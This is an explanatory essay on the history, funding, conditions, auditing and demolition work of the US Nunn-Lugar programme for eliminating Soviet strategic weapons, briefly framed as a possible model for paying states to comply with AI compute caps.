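# Cooperative Threat Reduction: American funding for dismantling Soviet nuclear arms, and whether it could be a model for AI compute caps

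## The Soviet arsenal in 1991 and the American decision to pay for its destruction

Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) is a US Defense Department programme that pays for securing and destroying weapons of mass destruction in other countries. It began under a law of December 1991, in the last weeks of the Soviet Union, and is still called Nunn-Lugar after the law's Senate sponsors, Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia, and Richard Lugar, a Republican from Indiana. Its original task was to deal with the arsenal the Soviet Union left in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The United States paid for much of the work as these four states cut up missiles, demolished silos and scrapped submarines. In their foreword to the Defense Department's own history of the programme, Harahan's *With Courage and Persistence* (2014), Nunn and Lugar put the total by then at more than 2,500 missiles, 1,187 launchers,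 33 submarines and 155 bombers.

A treaty already obliged the successor states to carry out much of this destruction, so the United States was, unusually, paying for reductions that the other side already had to make. It did so partly because of how the treaty counted weapons and partly because of the state of the Soviet economy in 1991.

### What START I required its parties to destroy

A strategic delivery system is a missile, bomber or submarine that carries a nuclear warhead to a target on another continent. The warhead is a separate, much smaller object that a crew can remove from the missile and drive away. The Soviet Union had three kinds of delivery system: intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), based in underground silos or on trucks and railcars; submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs); and heavy bombers.

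The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, on 31 July 1991 to limit their strategic nuclear arsenals. Article II (U.S. Department of State, *START Treaty*) gave each side seven years from entry into force to reduce its arsenal to 1,600 deployed delivery systems and 6,000 warheads. The interim limits were 2,100 delivery systems and 9,150 warheads after three years, then 1,900 and 7,950 after five. Each side could keep no more than 154 "heavy" ICBMs, the largest class. In practice, this limit affected only the Soviet SS-18 and halved the force of 308. The treaty entered into force on 5 December 1994, so the final deadline fell in December 2001.

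The warhead figure comes from START I's counting rules, not from a count of actual warheads. The parties attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, such as ten to an SS-18. A Soviet bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles normally counted as eight warheads, and a bomber with other nuclear arms as one. START I did not require the parties to dismantle any warheads. They had to eliminate launchers, because Article III counted every deployed launcher as holding a missile, even after its owner had removed the missile.

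By July 2001, Ukraine had sent all its nuclear warheads to Russia, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces* still lists it with 13 missiles and 130 warheads because it had not finished destroying the delivery systems.

The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* (U.S. Department of State, 1996) sets out the treaty's rules for destruction. For a silo, workers had to remove or wreck the door, then dig out the shaft to a depth of at least eight metres or blast it to at least six, all within 180 days of starting. The hole then had to stay open for another 90 days so that the other side's satellites could see it. For a submarine, a shipyard had to cut out the missile section or remove the launch tubes together with the hull around them. For missiles from mobile launchers, crews had to burn or blow up any solid fuel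 still inside, then crush, flatten, cut or explode what remained of the motors, all while inspectors watched. But for missiles from silos and submarines, the owner could choose any method that left them inoperable.

All this takes heavy machinery, explosives and skilled crews, and it involves jobs the treaty doesn't list. Many Soviet missiles ran on toxic, corrosive liquid propellant, which crews have to drain, move and neutralise before they can safely cut up the tanks. For missile submarines, the elimination rules deal only with the launch tubes, but a shipyard that cuts one apart also has to remove the spent fuel from its nuclear reactor, find somewhere to store it and seal the reactor compartment.

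At the cheap end of the range, Bradley (2014), writing in a trade newsletter, put the cost of eliminating 50 deactivated Minuteman silos in Montana at $6 million, or $120,000 each. That work was done in a wealthy country under a later treaty, New START, and contractors filled the launch tubes with earth and gravel and buried the doors. START I did not accept filling alone and required making a hole at the silo first.

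### An arsenal with four owners

The best count of what the Soviet Union had comes from START I's own data exchange. Before signing, the two governments gave each other lists of their forces as of 1 September 1990. They settled on that date late in the year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, to leave time for studying each other's figures before signature. The Soviet totals, as the Arms Control Association tabulated them, stand here beside the ceilings that the treaty set:

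| | Delivery systems | Counted warheads |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 1,398 | 6,612 |
| SLBMs | 940 | 2,804 |
| Heavy bombers | 162 | 855 |
| Total, September 1990 | 2,500 | 10,271 |
| START I ceiling | 1,600 | 6,000 |

Harahan gives the same figures in his introduction but mislabels them as 940 submarines carrying 2,804 missiles. The correct count is 940 missiles carrying 2,804 warheads. A Soviet missile submarine carried between 12 and 20 missiles, so the fleet had about sixty boats.

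The Soviet side therefore had to eliminate 900 delivery systems. The American side had to make a comparable cut of 646, from 2,246. The treaty had no clause about who would pay for the cuts, and in July 1991 both governments presumably expected to pay for their own.

The table covers only strategic arms. Harahan puts the whole Soviet stockpile at about 27,000 weapons, including the shorter-range "tactical" ones that START I did not cover. The table also soon went out of date. On 5 October 1991 the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that he would go down to 5,000 counted warheads instead of the treaty's 6,000, and would take 503 ICBMs off alert. According to an American memorandum from that month, posted by The Black Vault, an online archive of declassified documents, the announcement included some missiles that the Soviets had already deactivated since the data exchange. Part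 of the reduction was therefore under way before Congress had approved any money for it, and that part cannot be credited to American funding.

The Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty, dissolved in December 1991, leaving its strategic weapons in four countries. In their foreword to Harahan's history, Nunn and Lugar write that Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus suddenly became the third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear powers in the world. The 43rd Rocket Army alone, headquartered at Vinnytsia in Ukraine, had 35,000 men and more than 1,300 warheads across Ukraine and Belarus. Harahan estimates that this was a larger arsenal than the strategic forces of Britain, France and China combined.

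The political structure and financing behind the Soviet weapons complex had broken down, and the two senators recall in the same foreword that its scientists, engineers and officers faced the prospect of no pay. Even after the first alarm had passed, Russia's economy remained extremely weak, and newspapers were reporting Russian nuclear material on the black market in Western Europe. On 23 May 1992, Russia, Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan signed the Lisbon Protocol with the United States, which made all four parties to START I in place of the Soviet Union. Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan also agreed to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons.

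### From the August coup to the December law

The United States decided to pay for the destruction of Soviet weapons in the autumn of 1991, shortly before the Soviet Union dissolved. In August, hardliners in Moscow had tried to take power from Gorbachev. The coup collapsed within days, but it left people in Washington wondering who had controlled the nuclear arsenal during that time. Gorbachev asked for Western help in dismantling some of the weapons, and President George H. W. Bush proposed that the two countries cooperate on storing, transporting and destroying them.

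Congress's first attempt at a response failed. Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, joined Nunn in proposing to let the President move up to $1 billion of defence money into aid for the Soviet Union. The package included humanitarian relief and help converting arms factories to civilian work. The United States was coming out of a recession and entering an election year, and many members saw the proposal as simply a foreign aid bill. Aspin and Nunn withdrew it in mid-November.

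Less than two weeks later the Senate passed a narrower version by a huge margin. The Harvard study *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, by Kurt Campbell, Ashton Carter, Steven Miller and Charles Zraket, helped bring this about. It examined what happens to the custody of nuclear weapons when the state around them breaks up. The safeguards on Soviet weapons were largely people and institutions, which could fail even if every lock worked. Carter, a physicist who much later became Secretary of Defense, briefed Nunn and Lugar on the study, and then a larger group of senators. The proposal that came out of these meetings focused on weapons and dropped most of the general aid.

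On 25 November 1991 the Senate voted 86 to 8 in favour of the funding. The House agreed two days later, and Bush signed the bill on 12 December. The funding provisions, named the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991, form Title II of the U.S. Congress's *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991*, which mainly dealt with transferring surplus American tanks and artillery to NATO allies.

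Title II provided no new money. It allowed the President to transfer up to $400 million within the Defense Department's budget for fiscal year 1992, for recipients that he could certify as meeting six conditions. None of the money could come from training, depot maintenance or anything else that the Secretary of Defense judged essential to readiness. Congress also wanted the President to seek repayment where he thought it appropriate, in oil, minerals or industrial goods, some of which could go into the American strategic reserves. Part of the failed aid plan survived in a separate title, which allowed up to $100 million for flying in food and medical supplies. Its definition of humanitarian assistance excluded bulldozers, tractors, dump trucks and generators.

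The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*, a history of these programmes for members of Congress, describes three fears among supporters of the aid. The weapons might be divided among several new republics under unsafe and unstable arrangements. Somebody might seize, steal, sell or use one, especially if the custody system disintegrated. Weapons, components or expertise might also leak out of the former Soviet Union and speed up proliferation elsewhere. Nunn told the Senate that the world was on the verge of either the greatest destruction of nuclear weapons in history or their greatest proliferation.

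These fears concerned warheads, materials and people, but START I did not require its parties to destroy warheads or materials. The program also covered silos and submarines because American officials wanted the arms control treaties to survive the Soviet Union's collapse. The act allowed for the destruction of "nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, and other weapons", a phrase broad enough to include delivery systems. In Harahan's account, the treaties "were the key", and the United States offered equipment and expertise so that the four states could meet their START obligations.

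Opponents thought the funding was foreign aid under another name, and that a defence budget should buy American defence. Joseph Biden, then a senator, replied that the United States would be "assisting ourselves". Some opponents also argued that American help would leave the Soviet Union with more of its own money for new weapons. Members of Congress continued this argument for the next twenty years, disagreeing about additionality and fungibility. Additionality is the share of a subsidised result that would not have happened, or not so soon, without the subsidy. Gorbachev's announcement of October 1991 is a reason to suspect that additionality was incomplete. Fungibility is the recipient's freedom to spend elsewhere the money that the subsidy saves it, and it worried the senators who expected American aid to end up as new Soviet missiles.

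A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power that a developer may use to train an AI system or that anyone may gather in one place. Proposals differ over where to set the limit. Parties above it would have to destroy AI chips that they had paid a great deal for, switch them off or move them to monitored sites, and some of those parties might be poorer than the states that most want the cap. Someone may then suggest that the richer states pay. Nunn-Lugar is a case where that was tried between countries that had spent forty years preparing to destroy each other. Its two founders concluded in 2014 that "even under conditions of rivalry and distrust, cooperation is possible".

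## How the money moved from Congress to the demolition site

From December 1991 the Pentagon had authority to spend up to $400 million on the Soviet arsenal. It spent less than $30 million in the first year, according to Woolf (2002), *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*, a guide to the programme for members of Congress. The law did not let American officials simply fly out to the four successor states and quickly help dismantle the weapons, as many members had expected. Congress had to authorise the money and the President had to certify the recipient. Diplomats then negotiated an umbrella agreement with each country and a separate agreement for each project. Only after that could the Pentagon sign a contract, and the contractor ship a crane or send a crew. American auditors might later check where the equipment was.

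### Authorisation and notice

For its first two years the programme had no budget of its own and relied on transfers. Under the 1991 act the first transfer had to come from operations and maintenance or from working capital, so the programme at first competed with offices that had their own plans for the money. Congress allowed a second transfer of $400 million in fiscal 1993. From fiscal 1994 the Clinton administration requested separate funds each year, and Congress appropriated them.

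The U.S. Congress also wrote bookkeeping rules into the act. The White House budget director had to confirm that the spending counted as defence under that year's budget caps. Goods from existing military stocks cost the programme nothing if the President directed that they not be replaced, which gave the Pentagon a reason to check its stocks before buying anything. At least 15 days before obligating any money (legally committing it to a purpose), the President had to send Congress a report naming the account, the amount and the planned activity.

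At first the administration could choose the projects. By fiscal 1995 Congress was approving or rejecting the request area by area, and it also wanted audit reports, reports on arms control compliance and a multiyear plan.

### The six conditions

Before a state could receive any help with destroying weapons, the President had to certify to Congress that it was "committed to" six things:

1. investing substantially of its own resources in dismantling or destroying the weapons;
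2. forgoing military modernisation beyond its legitimate defence requirements, and not replacing the weapons of mass destruction that it destroyed;
3. keeping fissile material and other parts from destroyed nuclear weapons out of new ones;
4. helping the United States to verify the destruction carried out under the programme;
5. complying with all relevant arms control agreements;
6. observing internationally recognised human rights, including the protection of minorities.

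The investment and modernisation conditions addressed the worry about fungibility. A follow-up law in 1992, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Demilitarization of Former Soviet Union*, required the certification every year. It also narrowed the investment condition, so that only recipients already obliged to destroy the weapons, by treaty or otherwise, had to contribute to the work.

The act doesn't set numerical thresholds for these conditions or define a substantial investment or a legitimate defence requirement, and the President could infer a commitment from what a country's leaders told him. The Clinton administration certified all four states every year through fiscal 1997. It had doubts about Russia's compliance with agreements on chemical and biological weapons, but relied on President Boris Yeltsin's assurances that he would resolve them. It cited a Russian agreement to sell the United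 States 500 tonnes of weapons uranium as evidence that Russia was not putting old bomb material into new warheads. Woolf reports that critics said Americans had no way of knowing what Russia did with the rest of its bomb material. Russia was also building a new missile, the SS-27, but the administration said American negotiators had long wanted the Russians to switch to single-warhead missiles like this one.

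Failure to certify a recipient did delay work. Belarus lost its certification for fiscal 1998 over human rights abuses, but the last warheads had already left the country, so the United States lost little by withholding certification. In the far more important case of Russia, George W. Bush's administration announced in April 2002 that it could not certify the country's commitment to the chemical and biological weapons conventions. The administration had the same information as its predecessor, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon could not sign new contracts in Russia for most of the year.

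The administration had just declared the conditions unmet, but it wanted the programme to continue, so it asked Congress for the power to waive them. Congress granted this power for fiscal 2003 to 2005 and then without a time limit, though the President had to issue a new waiver every year. The Congress of 2007–08 removed the conditions from the programme.

Some members of Congress had spent years trying to make the conditions on the funding stricter. They proposed requiring Russia to comply, not just commit to complying, or to end all nuclear modernisation. Supporters of the programme thought that if Russia had to choose, it would keep modernising and leave its old missiles standing. This was a reasonable concern, because the only penalty in the law was to stop funding the destruction of weapons that the United States wanted destroyed.

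### The umbrella agreement

Certification made a state eligible, but the Pentagon could not spend money there until the state signed an umbrella agreement. This treaty-level contract set the legal status of American staff, contractors and goods. Russia signed one in June 1992, Belarus in October 1992, Ukraine in October 1993, and Kazakhstan in December 1993, two years after the law.

The *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (1992), where SSD stands for "safe, secure dismantlement", has fourteen short articles and places most of the obligations on Russia. Russia needed written American consent to pass the equipment to anyone else or use it for another purpose. It could not tax the work or charge duty on imports for it, and it had to protect the goods against seizure. It gave up claims against the United States and its contractors for damage to Russian property or injury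 to Russian personnel, and took responsibility for claims by third parties. Each country's contracts followed that country's law. On request, American representatives could examine how Russia was using the aid, "if possible" on site, and could inspect the records for three years after the agreement ended.

Either government could terminate the agreement on 90 days' notice, but Russia's duties on diversion, liability, immunity, tax and security would continue indefinitely afterwards. The United States promised no particular sum, because all its activities were "subject to availability of appropriated funds".

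Koch, a former American official, gives several reasons why Russia signed the agreement in *Cooperative Threat Reduction Negotiations*, her account of the talks, though she warns that her reading of Russian decisions is speculative. Russia could afford neither to keep its huge stockpile nor to get rid of it. Russia and the United States both wanted the warheads out of Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Their presidents were about to hold their first summit and needed something to sign. Russia was also a new state with hardly any law on taxing foreign aid or granting immunities, so the American draft, which followed older US defence assistance agreements, did not conflict with Russian law.

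At the same summit, the presidents tied the money to the pace of disarmament. Their joint understanding on deeper cuts provided that the two sides could finish some years before the final deadline if the United States helped pay for destroying the weapons in Russia. START II, which they signed in January 1993 and which never took effect, contained the same link.

The agreement was to last seven years because the negotiators expected the longest project, a store for fissile material at Mayak in the Urals, to take about that long to build. By 1999 the work was far from finished, and Russia had new laws that conflicted with the agreement. Russia asked for changes, mainly on tax, liability, audits and immunities, and the United States refused nearly all of them. In mid-May the Pentagon notified its contractors that all work in Russia would stop on 17 June unless the two sides signed an extension.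 The contracts required 30 days' notice, and American negotiators told the Russians beforehand that the notice was not a threat.

The notice helped the Russian ministries that gained from the programme to persuade the others. The Russian side then proposed applying the extension provisionally, without waiting for parliament to ratify it. Koch thinks the breadth of the agreement helped too. Either government might have let a single project end over a liability clause, but if the whole agreement had lapsed, work on submarines, missiles, warhead transport and chemical weapons would have stopped on the same day. The agreement was renewed again in 2006 and expired on 17 June 2013. The White House's *United States and the Russian Federation Sign New Bilateral Framework* (2013) announced a narrower successor that day.

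### From a request to a contract

In principle the recipient chose what it wanted, and Harahan describes a programme that responded to specific requests. Russia asked for more help after the rouble collapsed in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 its generals asked for help moving hundreds of warheads by rail to central storage. But Heather Wilson, in a 1993–94 article that Woolf quotes, traced the early gifts of armoured blankets, storage containers and rail cars to ideas that Americans had picked up from Russian delegates at cocktail parties.

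Recipients could also refuse American help. Washington wanted to spend more on guarding warheads and materials, but Russian officials insisted that they could dismantle warheads themselves, and the atomic energy ministry resisted letting Americans into the places that held most of the nuclear material. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus said that they could not eliminate their weapons without money. As a result, a growing share of the funds went to destroying missiles and silos.

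Once the two sides had agreed on a project, they negotiated an implementing agreement that described the work and its sequence, set the American contribution and specified what access the Americans would have. American negotiators had trouble finding out which official was responsible for what in states that were only months old. Some officials were suspicious of the offer, and some would open Russian nuclear sites only if Russians could visit American ones. The Pentagon usually sent Congress its 15-day notice during these talks. Once the agreement was signed, the Pentagon could obligate the money, and it then paid its contractors as the work progressed, often over several years.

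*Russian Nuclear Weapons*, July 1992 testimony by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that most of the $400 million did not yet have a project. Some analysts blamed the first Bush administration. They said it considered the programme premature and preferred to spend defence money on American defence. The administration sent negotiators to Moscow for long discussions but identified few projects until Congress grew impatient.

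The administration also had to coordinate several agencies. The Pentagon held the money, the State Department negotiated the agreements, and the Energy Department had the experts on nuclear materials. Even when a project was ready, the Pentagon's contracting officers followed their standard bidding procedures, and the programme didn't get its own office to speed this up until early 1994.

After three years, two administrations had obligated $434 million and spent only about a tenth of the $1.2 billion that Congress had provided. Authority to spend another $329 million had lapsed, so part of the early programme existed only on paper. The pace then picked up sharply, and by January 2001 obligations had passed $2.6 billion. A year later the accounts that Woolf reproduces stood as follows, in millions of dollars:

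| Recipient | Notified to Congress | Obligated | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2,320 | 1,818 | 1,367 |
| Ukraine | 661.7 | 592 | 537.3 |
| Kazakhstan | 163.5 | 156 | 147.6 |
| Belarus | 70.0 | 69.4 | 68.7 |
| Other | 333.6 | 291 | 260 |

The Pentagon had spent almost all the money it had announced for Belarus, but ten years after the law passed, it had spent 59 percent of the money it had announced for Russia.

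### From cranes to contractors

The United States provided goods and services, not cash, for destroying weapons. Nunn told the Senate in 1996 that "we are not furnishing cash to the Russians", so they had nothing to divert to other military programmes. This helped protect the money from theft, but it did less to stop Russia from spending elsewhere what it saved by receiving equipment such as cranes for free.

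A separate Energy Department programme funded civilian research by former weapons scientists. According to the Congressional Research Service, the auditors found in 1999 that American weapons laboratories had spent nearly half of the funds. Russian institutes had received only about a third, after officials there took taxes, fees and other charges. In response, Congress limited the laboratories' share to 35 percent and demanded a tax exemption like the one CTR already had.

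The 1991 act also called for American technology and American technicians "to the extent feasible", and a 1993 law stressed the private sector in particular. The 1991 act gives no reason, but a likely one is that members of Congress who disliked foreign aid could more easily vote for money that went to American companies. The preference also made the spending easier to check, because the Defense Contract Audit Agency could review the costs and audit the firms.

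In the early years the Pentagon mostly bought equipment, such as cranes, trucks, cutting tools and railcars, and expected local crews to do the dismantling. Recipients then told the Pentagon that they could no longer afford to finish the work and were falling behind schedule, so from the mid-1990s it hired American companies to coordinate the destruction. Equipment fell from 45 percent of the aid in 1994 to less than 1 percent in 2000, according to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2001).

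Equipment supplied on its own could also sit idle. The Pentagon bought 123 kilometres of fencing for warhead storage sites, but the Russian defence ministry, which wanted to install it itself, reportedly made little progress.

At sensitive sites, where Americans had limited or no access, the Pentagon often contracted directly with local enterprises. Russian shipyards cut up submarines under these contracts, which had a firm fixed price. The Pentagon paid for each milestone only after an American representative had inspected and accepted the work. Koch regards the jobs this created as essential in a few places that mattered to Moscow, though they had little effect on the Russian economy as a whole.

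In 2001 the Pentagon selected five "integrating contractors", American firms that carried out most projects with teams of subcontractors. It was not supervising them well. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005) found that key posts in the acquisition office responsible for oversight had been empty from 1998 to 2003. Other officials with little training in project management filled in. The Pentagon filled the posts only after two failed projects in Russia had cost nearly $200 million. It then divided each project into three phases, with a separate approval before it committed money to the next phase, and began meeting recipient governments twice a year to review what each side had promised.

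### Audits and examinations

The umbrella agreement had left the details of inspection for later, and the procedures that followed were fairly restrictive. The Pentagon had to give 30 days' notice of an audit and could audit each project at most three times a year. In 1994 the auditors reported that it had still not carried out any audits. In 2000 it completed only 14 of the 23 audits it had planned, mainly because of a disagreement with Russia about the procedures.

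These visits amounted to stocktaking. GAO auditors went along on two. On one, the Pentagon's team visited a business centre at Reutov, outside Moscow, and checked off about $270,000 worth of office equipment. On the other, the team compared inventory lists with photographs taken by the recipient's own officials. Neither team asked whether the project was achieving anything, because that was outside its instructions.

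The Pentagon tracked most of the aid through intelligence reports and its project managers, who made 70 visits between October 2000 and February 2001. The auditors concluded that the Pentagon could account for at least 95 percent of the aid by value using all three of its methods. Most of the rest was equipment at places Americans could not enter, including the sites where Russia stored and moved nuclear warheads.

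The 95 percent means that the Pentagon had reasonable assurance about where the goods were and whether contractors had done the work, but it is little evidence that the money was well spent. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2000) found that the Pentagon's accounting reports for 1997 and 1998 were late and incomplete.

Demolition was probably the easiest part of the programme to check, because START I required blown-up silos to stay open to satellite view, whoever paid for the explosives. Blankets supplied to protect warheads were harder to check because they went into closed depots.

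### What Congress would not pay for

For a short time the programme could pay for more than dismantling weapons. A 1993 law, in the U.S. Code's *Authority for programs to facilitate cooperative threat reduction*, allowed it to fund housing for officers who lost their posts when the weapons were removed, provided that dismantlement required the housing and no other funds were available. The law also allowed some environmental restoration at former military sites.

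The Clinton administration thought it needed to fund officer housing and environmental clean-up to persuade Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to give up their nuclear weapons. Several former Soviet republics had laws against demobilising a unit until its officers had civilian homes, which were very scarce. Ukraine and Belarus also said that the Soviet military had badly damaged the land around its missile bases, and they wanted help cleaning it up as part of closing the bases.

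Many members of Congress didn't accept this. Some said the money could house American veterans instead. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 1996 barred spending CTR money on officers' housing and peacekeeping exercises. The next year's act extended the ban to environmental restoration, job retraining and the conversion of arms factories. The act for fiscal 2000 made these bans permanent and also barred spending on the elimination of conventional weapons.

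Officers' housing was part of the incremental cost of disarmament, meaning the extra cost a party bears because it complies, net of any savings. Even with enough equipment, a commander could not close his regiment if he could not legally discharge officers who lacked housing. Congress was willing to pay for dismantling the missiles but left the housing for others to fund.

Congress also tried to stop the American share from growing. For fiscal 1998 it blocked money for START II eliminations in Russia until the Secretary of Defense certified that Russia had agreed to share the cost. It withheld money for the storage facility at Mayak until the two governments agreed on the total American contribution. The United States wanted to limit that contribution to $275 million, but Russia had neither accepted the figure nor produced its own share. By fiscal 2000 the Senate wanted to be notified whenever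 Russia asked the United States to take on more of a project's cost. Congress also cut off construction money for a Russian chemical weapons destruction plant in fiscal 2000 and 2001.

### The funding from 1992 to 2012

The yearly figures come from a table the Congressional Research Service published in March 2012. They are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation, and cover only the Pentagon's programme.

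| Fiscal year | Requested | Authorised | Fiscal year | Requested | Authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 400 | 400 | 2003 | 416.7 | 416.7 |
| 1993 | 400 | 400 | 2004 | 450.8 | 450.8 |
| 1994 | 400 | 400 | 2005 | 409.2 | 409.2 |
| 1995 | 400 | 400 | 2006 | 415.5 | 415.5 |
| 1996 | 371 | 300 | 2007 | 372.3 | 372.3 |
| 1997 | 328 | 364.9 | 2008 | 348.0 | 428.05 |
| 1998 | 382.2 | 382.2 | 2009 | 414.1 | 434.1 |
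| 1999 | 440.4 | 440.4 | 2010 | 404.1 | 424.1 |
| 2000 | 475.5 | 475.5 | 2011 | 522.5 | 522.5 |
| 2001 | 458.4 | 443.4 | 2012 | 508.2 | 508.2 |
| 2002 | 403 | 403 | 2013 | 519.1 | – |

The total authorisation of $8,790.85 million in the original table covers fiscal 1992 to 2012, not 1992 to 2010 as labelled. The yearly figures through 2010 add up to $7,760.15 million. The table's total also overstates what the Pentagon could spend, because some early authority lapsed.

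Despite the speeches about foreign aid, Congress authorised about $71 million more over the 21 years than presidents requested. The largest cut came in fiscal 1996, when the new Republican majority in the House wanted to reduce the programme to $200 million and settled with the Senate on $300 million.

The Pentagon's programme was the largest part of a wider effort. The Energy and State Departments took over several projects in the mid-1990s, and the United States had appropriated over $13 billion by 2012 for the work of all three departments. The Energy Department spent most of its share on securing nuclear material, and the State Department ran the centres that employed weapons scientists. The $13 billion therefore covers much more than dismantling Soviet missiles.

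Even the smaller figure is too high for that purpose. By January 2002, a little over half of what the Pentagon had spent had gone to destruction and dismantlement of all kinds, including chemical weapons. The budget for strategic offensive arms elimination in Russia paid for destroying long-range missiles, submarines and their launchers. It then fell from $133.4 million in fiscal 2002 to $57.6 million in fiscal 2004, about an eighth of that year's programme.

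## Destroying missiles, silos, bombers and submarines in Russia: the work and its price

Russian officers decided which weapons to retire and when, and where to demolish them. Military crews and technicians from the atomic energy ministry removed the warheads. The weapon then passed to the Ministry of Defence Industry, where Nikolai Shumkov and a staff of 20 to 30 planned eliminations for the whole country. From there it went to a shipyard, a missile plant or a demolition crew. The United States had little say in any of this. It became involved at the demolition stage, and its contribution changed a good deal during the 1990s.

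At first the United States sent tools. Harahan describes a Russian state programme, begun in 1992–93, in which Russia set the schedule and financed the work. By 1997 the arrangement was failing. Shumkov recalled that the Russian budget had "absolutely no money" for treaty obligations, and the Pentagon raised its five-year request to Congress for Russian eliminations from $365 million to $964 million. Russian rocket officers had also been watching American contractors and local crews in Ukraine dismantle a missile army faster than the Russians had ever seen it done. From then on the United States increasingly paid for the labour as well as the tools.

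### Liquid-fuelled missiles and their silos

Dismantling the SS-18, the heavy missile whose numbers START I halved, took more steps than dismantling any other land-based weapon. Once the warheads were off, a crew lifted the missile out of its silo and drained its fuel, which the Russians call heptyl, and its oxidiser, amyl, which lets the fuel burn without air. Tanker trucks took both liquids to the missile division's depot. The empty missile went by rail to a plant at Surovatikha, where workers purged the residue, then cut and crushed the shell. Brown and Root, an American engineering firm, began refitting this plant in 2000. A second plant, at Piban'shur, handled SS-17s and SS-19s. Together, the plants were supposed to eliminate 366 missiles by 2007.

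A separate crew destroyed the silo. The elimination protocol published by the U.S. Department of State required the owner to first move all missiles and support equipment at least 1,000 metres away. The crew then dug or blasted a hole, and once it reached the depth the treaty required, the silo stopped counting as a deployed missile. Satellites verified the work, so no inspector had to be there.

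Russia planned to eliminate 154 SS-18s in this way, along with 16 underground launch control centres. The American firm Bechtel took on the silo work in 2000 as integrating contractor, starting with a missile division near Aleysk, and hired Russian enterprises to do the demolition. Jim Reid, a senior official of the programme, said the job needed more scheduling and oversight than his office could provide. Many Russian defence analysts complained that keeping American managers and staff at remote bases was extraordinarily expensive.

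The clearest figure in Harahan's account for the price of eliminating a silo comes from Kazakhstan. In February 2002 the American ambassador announced $6 million for eliminating six silos at a missile test site there. That was $1 million each, about eight times the $120,000 for a Minuteman silo in Montana. Some of the difference comes from START I's stricter rules, and the rest probably reflects the cost of sending American managers and machinery to Central Asia.

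Disposing of the missiles' liquid propellants was a bigger job than scrapping their metal. In 1993 Russian specialists estimated that the country had to dispose of 33,000 tons of heptyl, a fuel, and 135,000 tons of amyl, an oxidiser, from both submarine and land-based missiles. The United States bought 125 flatbed railcars, 670 tank containers and seven cranes to move the propellants, and by 2001 it had committed $47.8 million to transport and temporary storage. Bechtel also built two mobile systems for turning the oxidiser into nitric acid, which had cost $17.1 million by mid-2002. The United States built a plant for the heptyl too, but no heptyl was ever delivered to it.

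Russia eliminated its older missiles mostly by itself. According to *The Russian Strategic Forces*, it had dismantled all its SS-11s, SS-13s and SS-17s by the beginning of 1996. In its treaty report for 1997, Russia declared 489 land-based missiles eliminated, 326 of them SS-11s. Crews at the elimination sites used American saws and cranes, but Russia was still paying for the work in those years. Russian crews dismantled silos more slowly, completing only 54 in 1997.

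### Solid-fuelled missiles and their launchers

The propellant in a solid-fuelled missile is a hard mass that can't be drained from the motor casing, so it is usually burned there. Russia had more than 900 solid-fuel motors to destroy, containing about 19,200 tons of propellant, and no facility for doing it. Most of the motors came from the SS-25, a single-warhead missile carried on a large truck. The rest came from the SS-24, which carried ten warheads and was based on special trains or in silos.

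When the rocket forces retired a missile, it went by rail to a disassembly plant, where workers removed it from its launch canister and separated the stages. The motors then went to Perm or Krasnoarmeysk to be burned. Inspectors had a much larger role in this work than at the silos, presumably because a truck-mounted missile is easier to hide than a silo. They checked each missile's type and serial identifier before the work began, and stayed until workers had destroyed the burnt-out casings and the launch canister.

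The protocol required only part of the launcher truck to be destroyed. Workers removed the arm that raises the missile and cut the arm's frame in two. They took off the levelling supports and launch equipment, cut away the mountings and sawed at least 0.78 metres off the chassis behind the rear axle. Russia could use what was left as an ordinary heavy vehicle, provided nobody welded anything on to lengthen it. Workers removed a rail launcher's arm in the same way, then cut the whole railcar in half.

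The United States had planned to build a closed burning plant at Votkinsk, but Russia cancelled it in January 2003 because of local opposition. Reid and Shumkov spent the next 18 months negotiating a replacement, which they called "cash-on-delivery". Russia renovated the open burning site at Perm with its own money and burned the motors there. It then showed the empty casings to the American project manager, who certified them and arranged payment. The United States also paid to bring the missiles to Perm. Harahan reports that this worked well. The Americans no longer had to design or manage a plant in a town that didn't want it, and they paid for the burning only after it was done.

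The SS-24 group was fairly small, with 42 missiles for trains and 14 for silos, according to Defense Daily, which dates the start of the American-funded work to September 2000. The trains had rusted in their garrisons for so many years that contractors had to repair the railcars before moving them to the transfer site at Bryansk. Arnaudo, in *Threat Reduction Programs Meet Benchmarks*, reports that the Pentagon announced the elimination of the last SS-24 on 9 April 2008.

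The SS-25s took longer. In 1997 Russia asked for help with up to 400 missiles, 360 launchers and 1,600 support vehicles. But the rocket forces wanted to retire SS-25s only as fast as the new SS-27 came into service, in case the new missile was delayed. The Americans wanted a firm schedule because they had to commit money to contractors several years ahead. Russia controlled the missiles, so it got its way. The new plants were also behind schedule, and the first SS-25 regiment was not retired until 2003.

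### Heavy bombers

Bombers were the simplest of these weapons to destroy. The owner could first remove and keep the engines and most of the equipment. A crew then cut off the tail section, and the aircraft no longer counted under the treaty. After that, the crew removed the wings, by any method, and cut the fuselage in two in the area where the wings had been attached. The cuts through the fuselage had to be at places that were obviously not assembly joints, so that nobody could bolt the aircraft back together. The crew had to finish within 60 days, and the pieces then lay in the open for up to 90 more.

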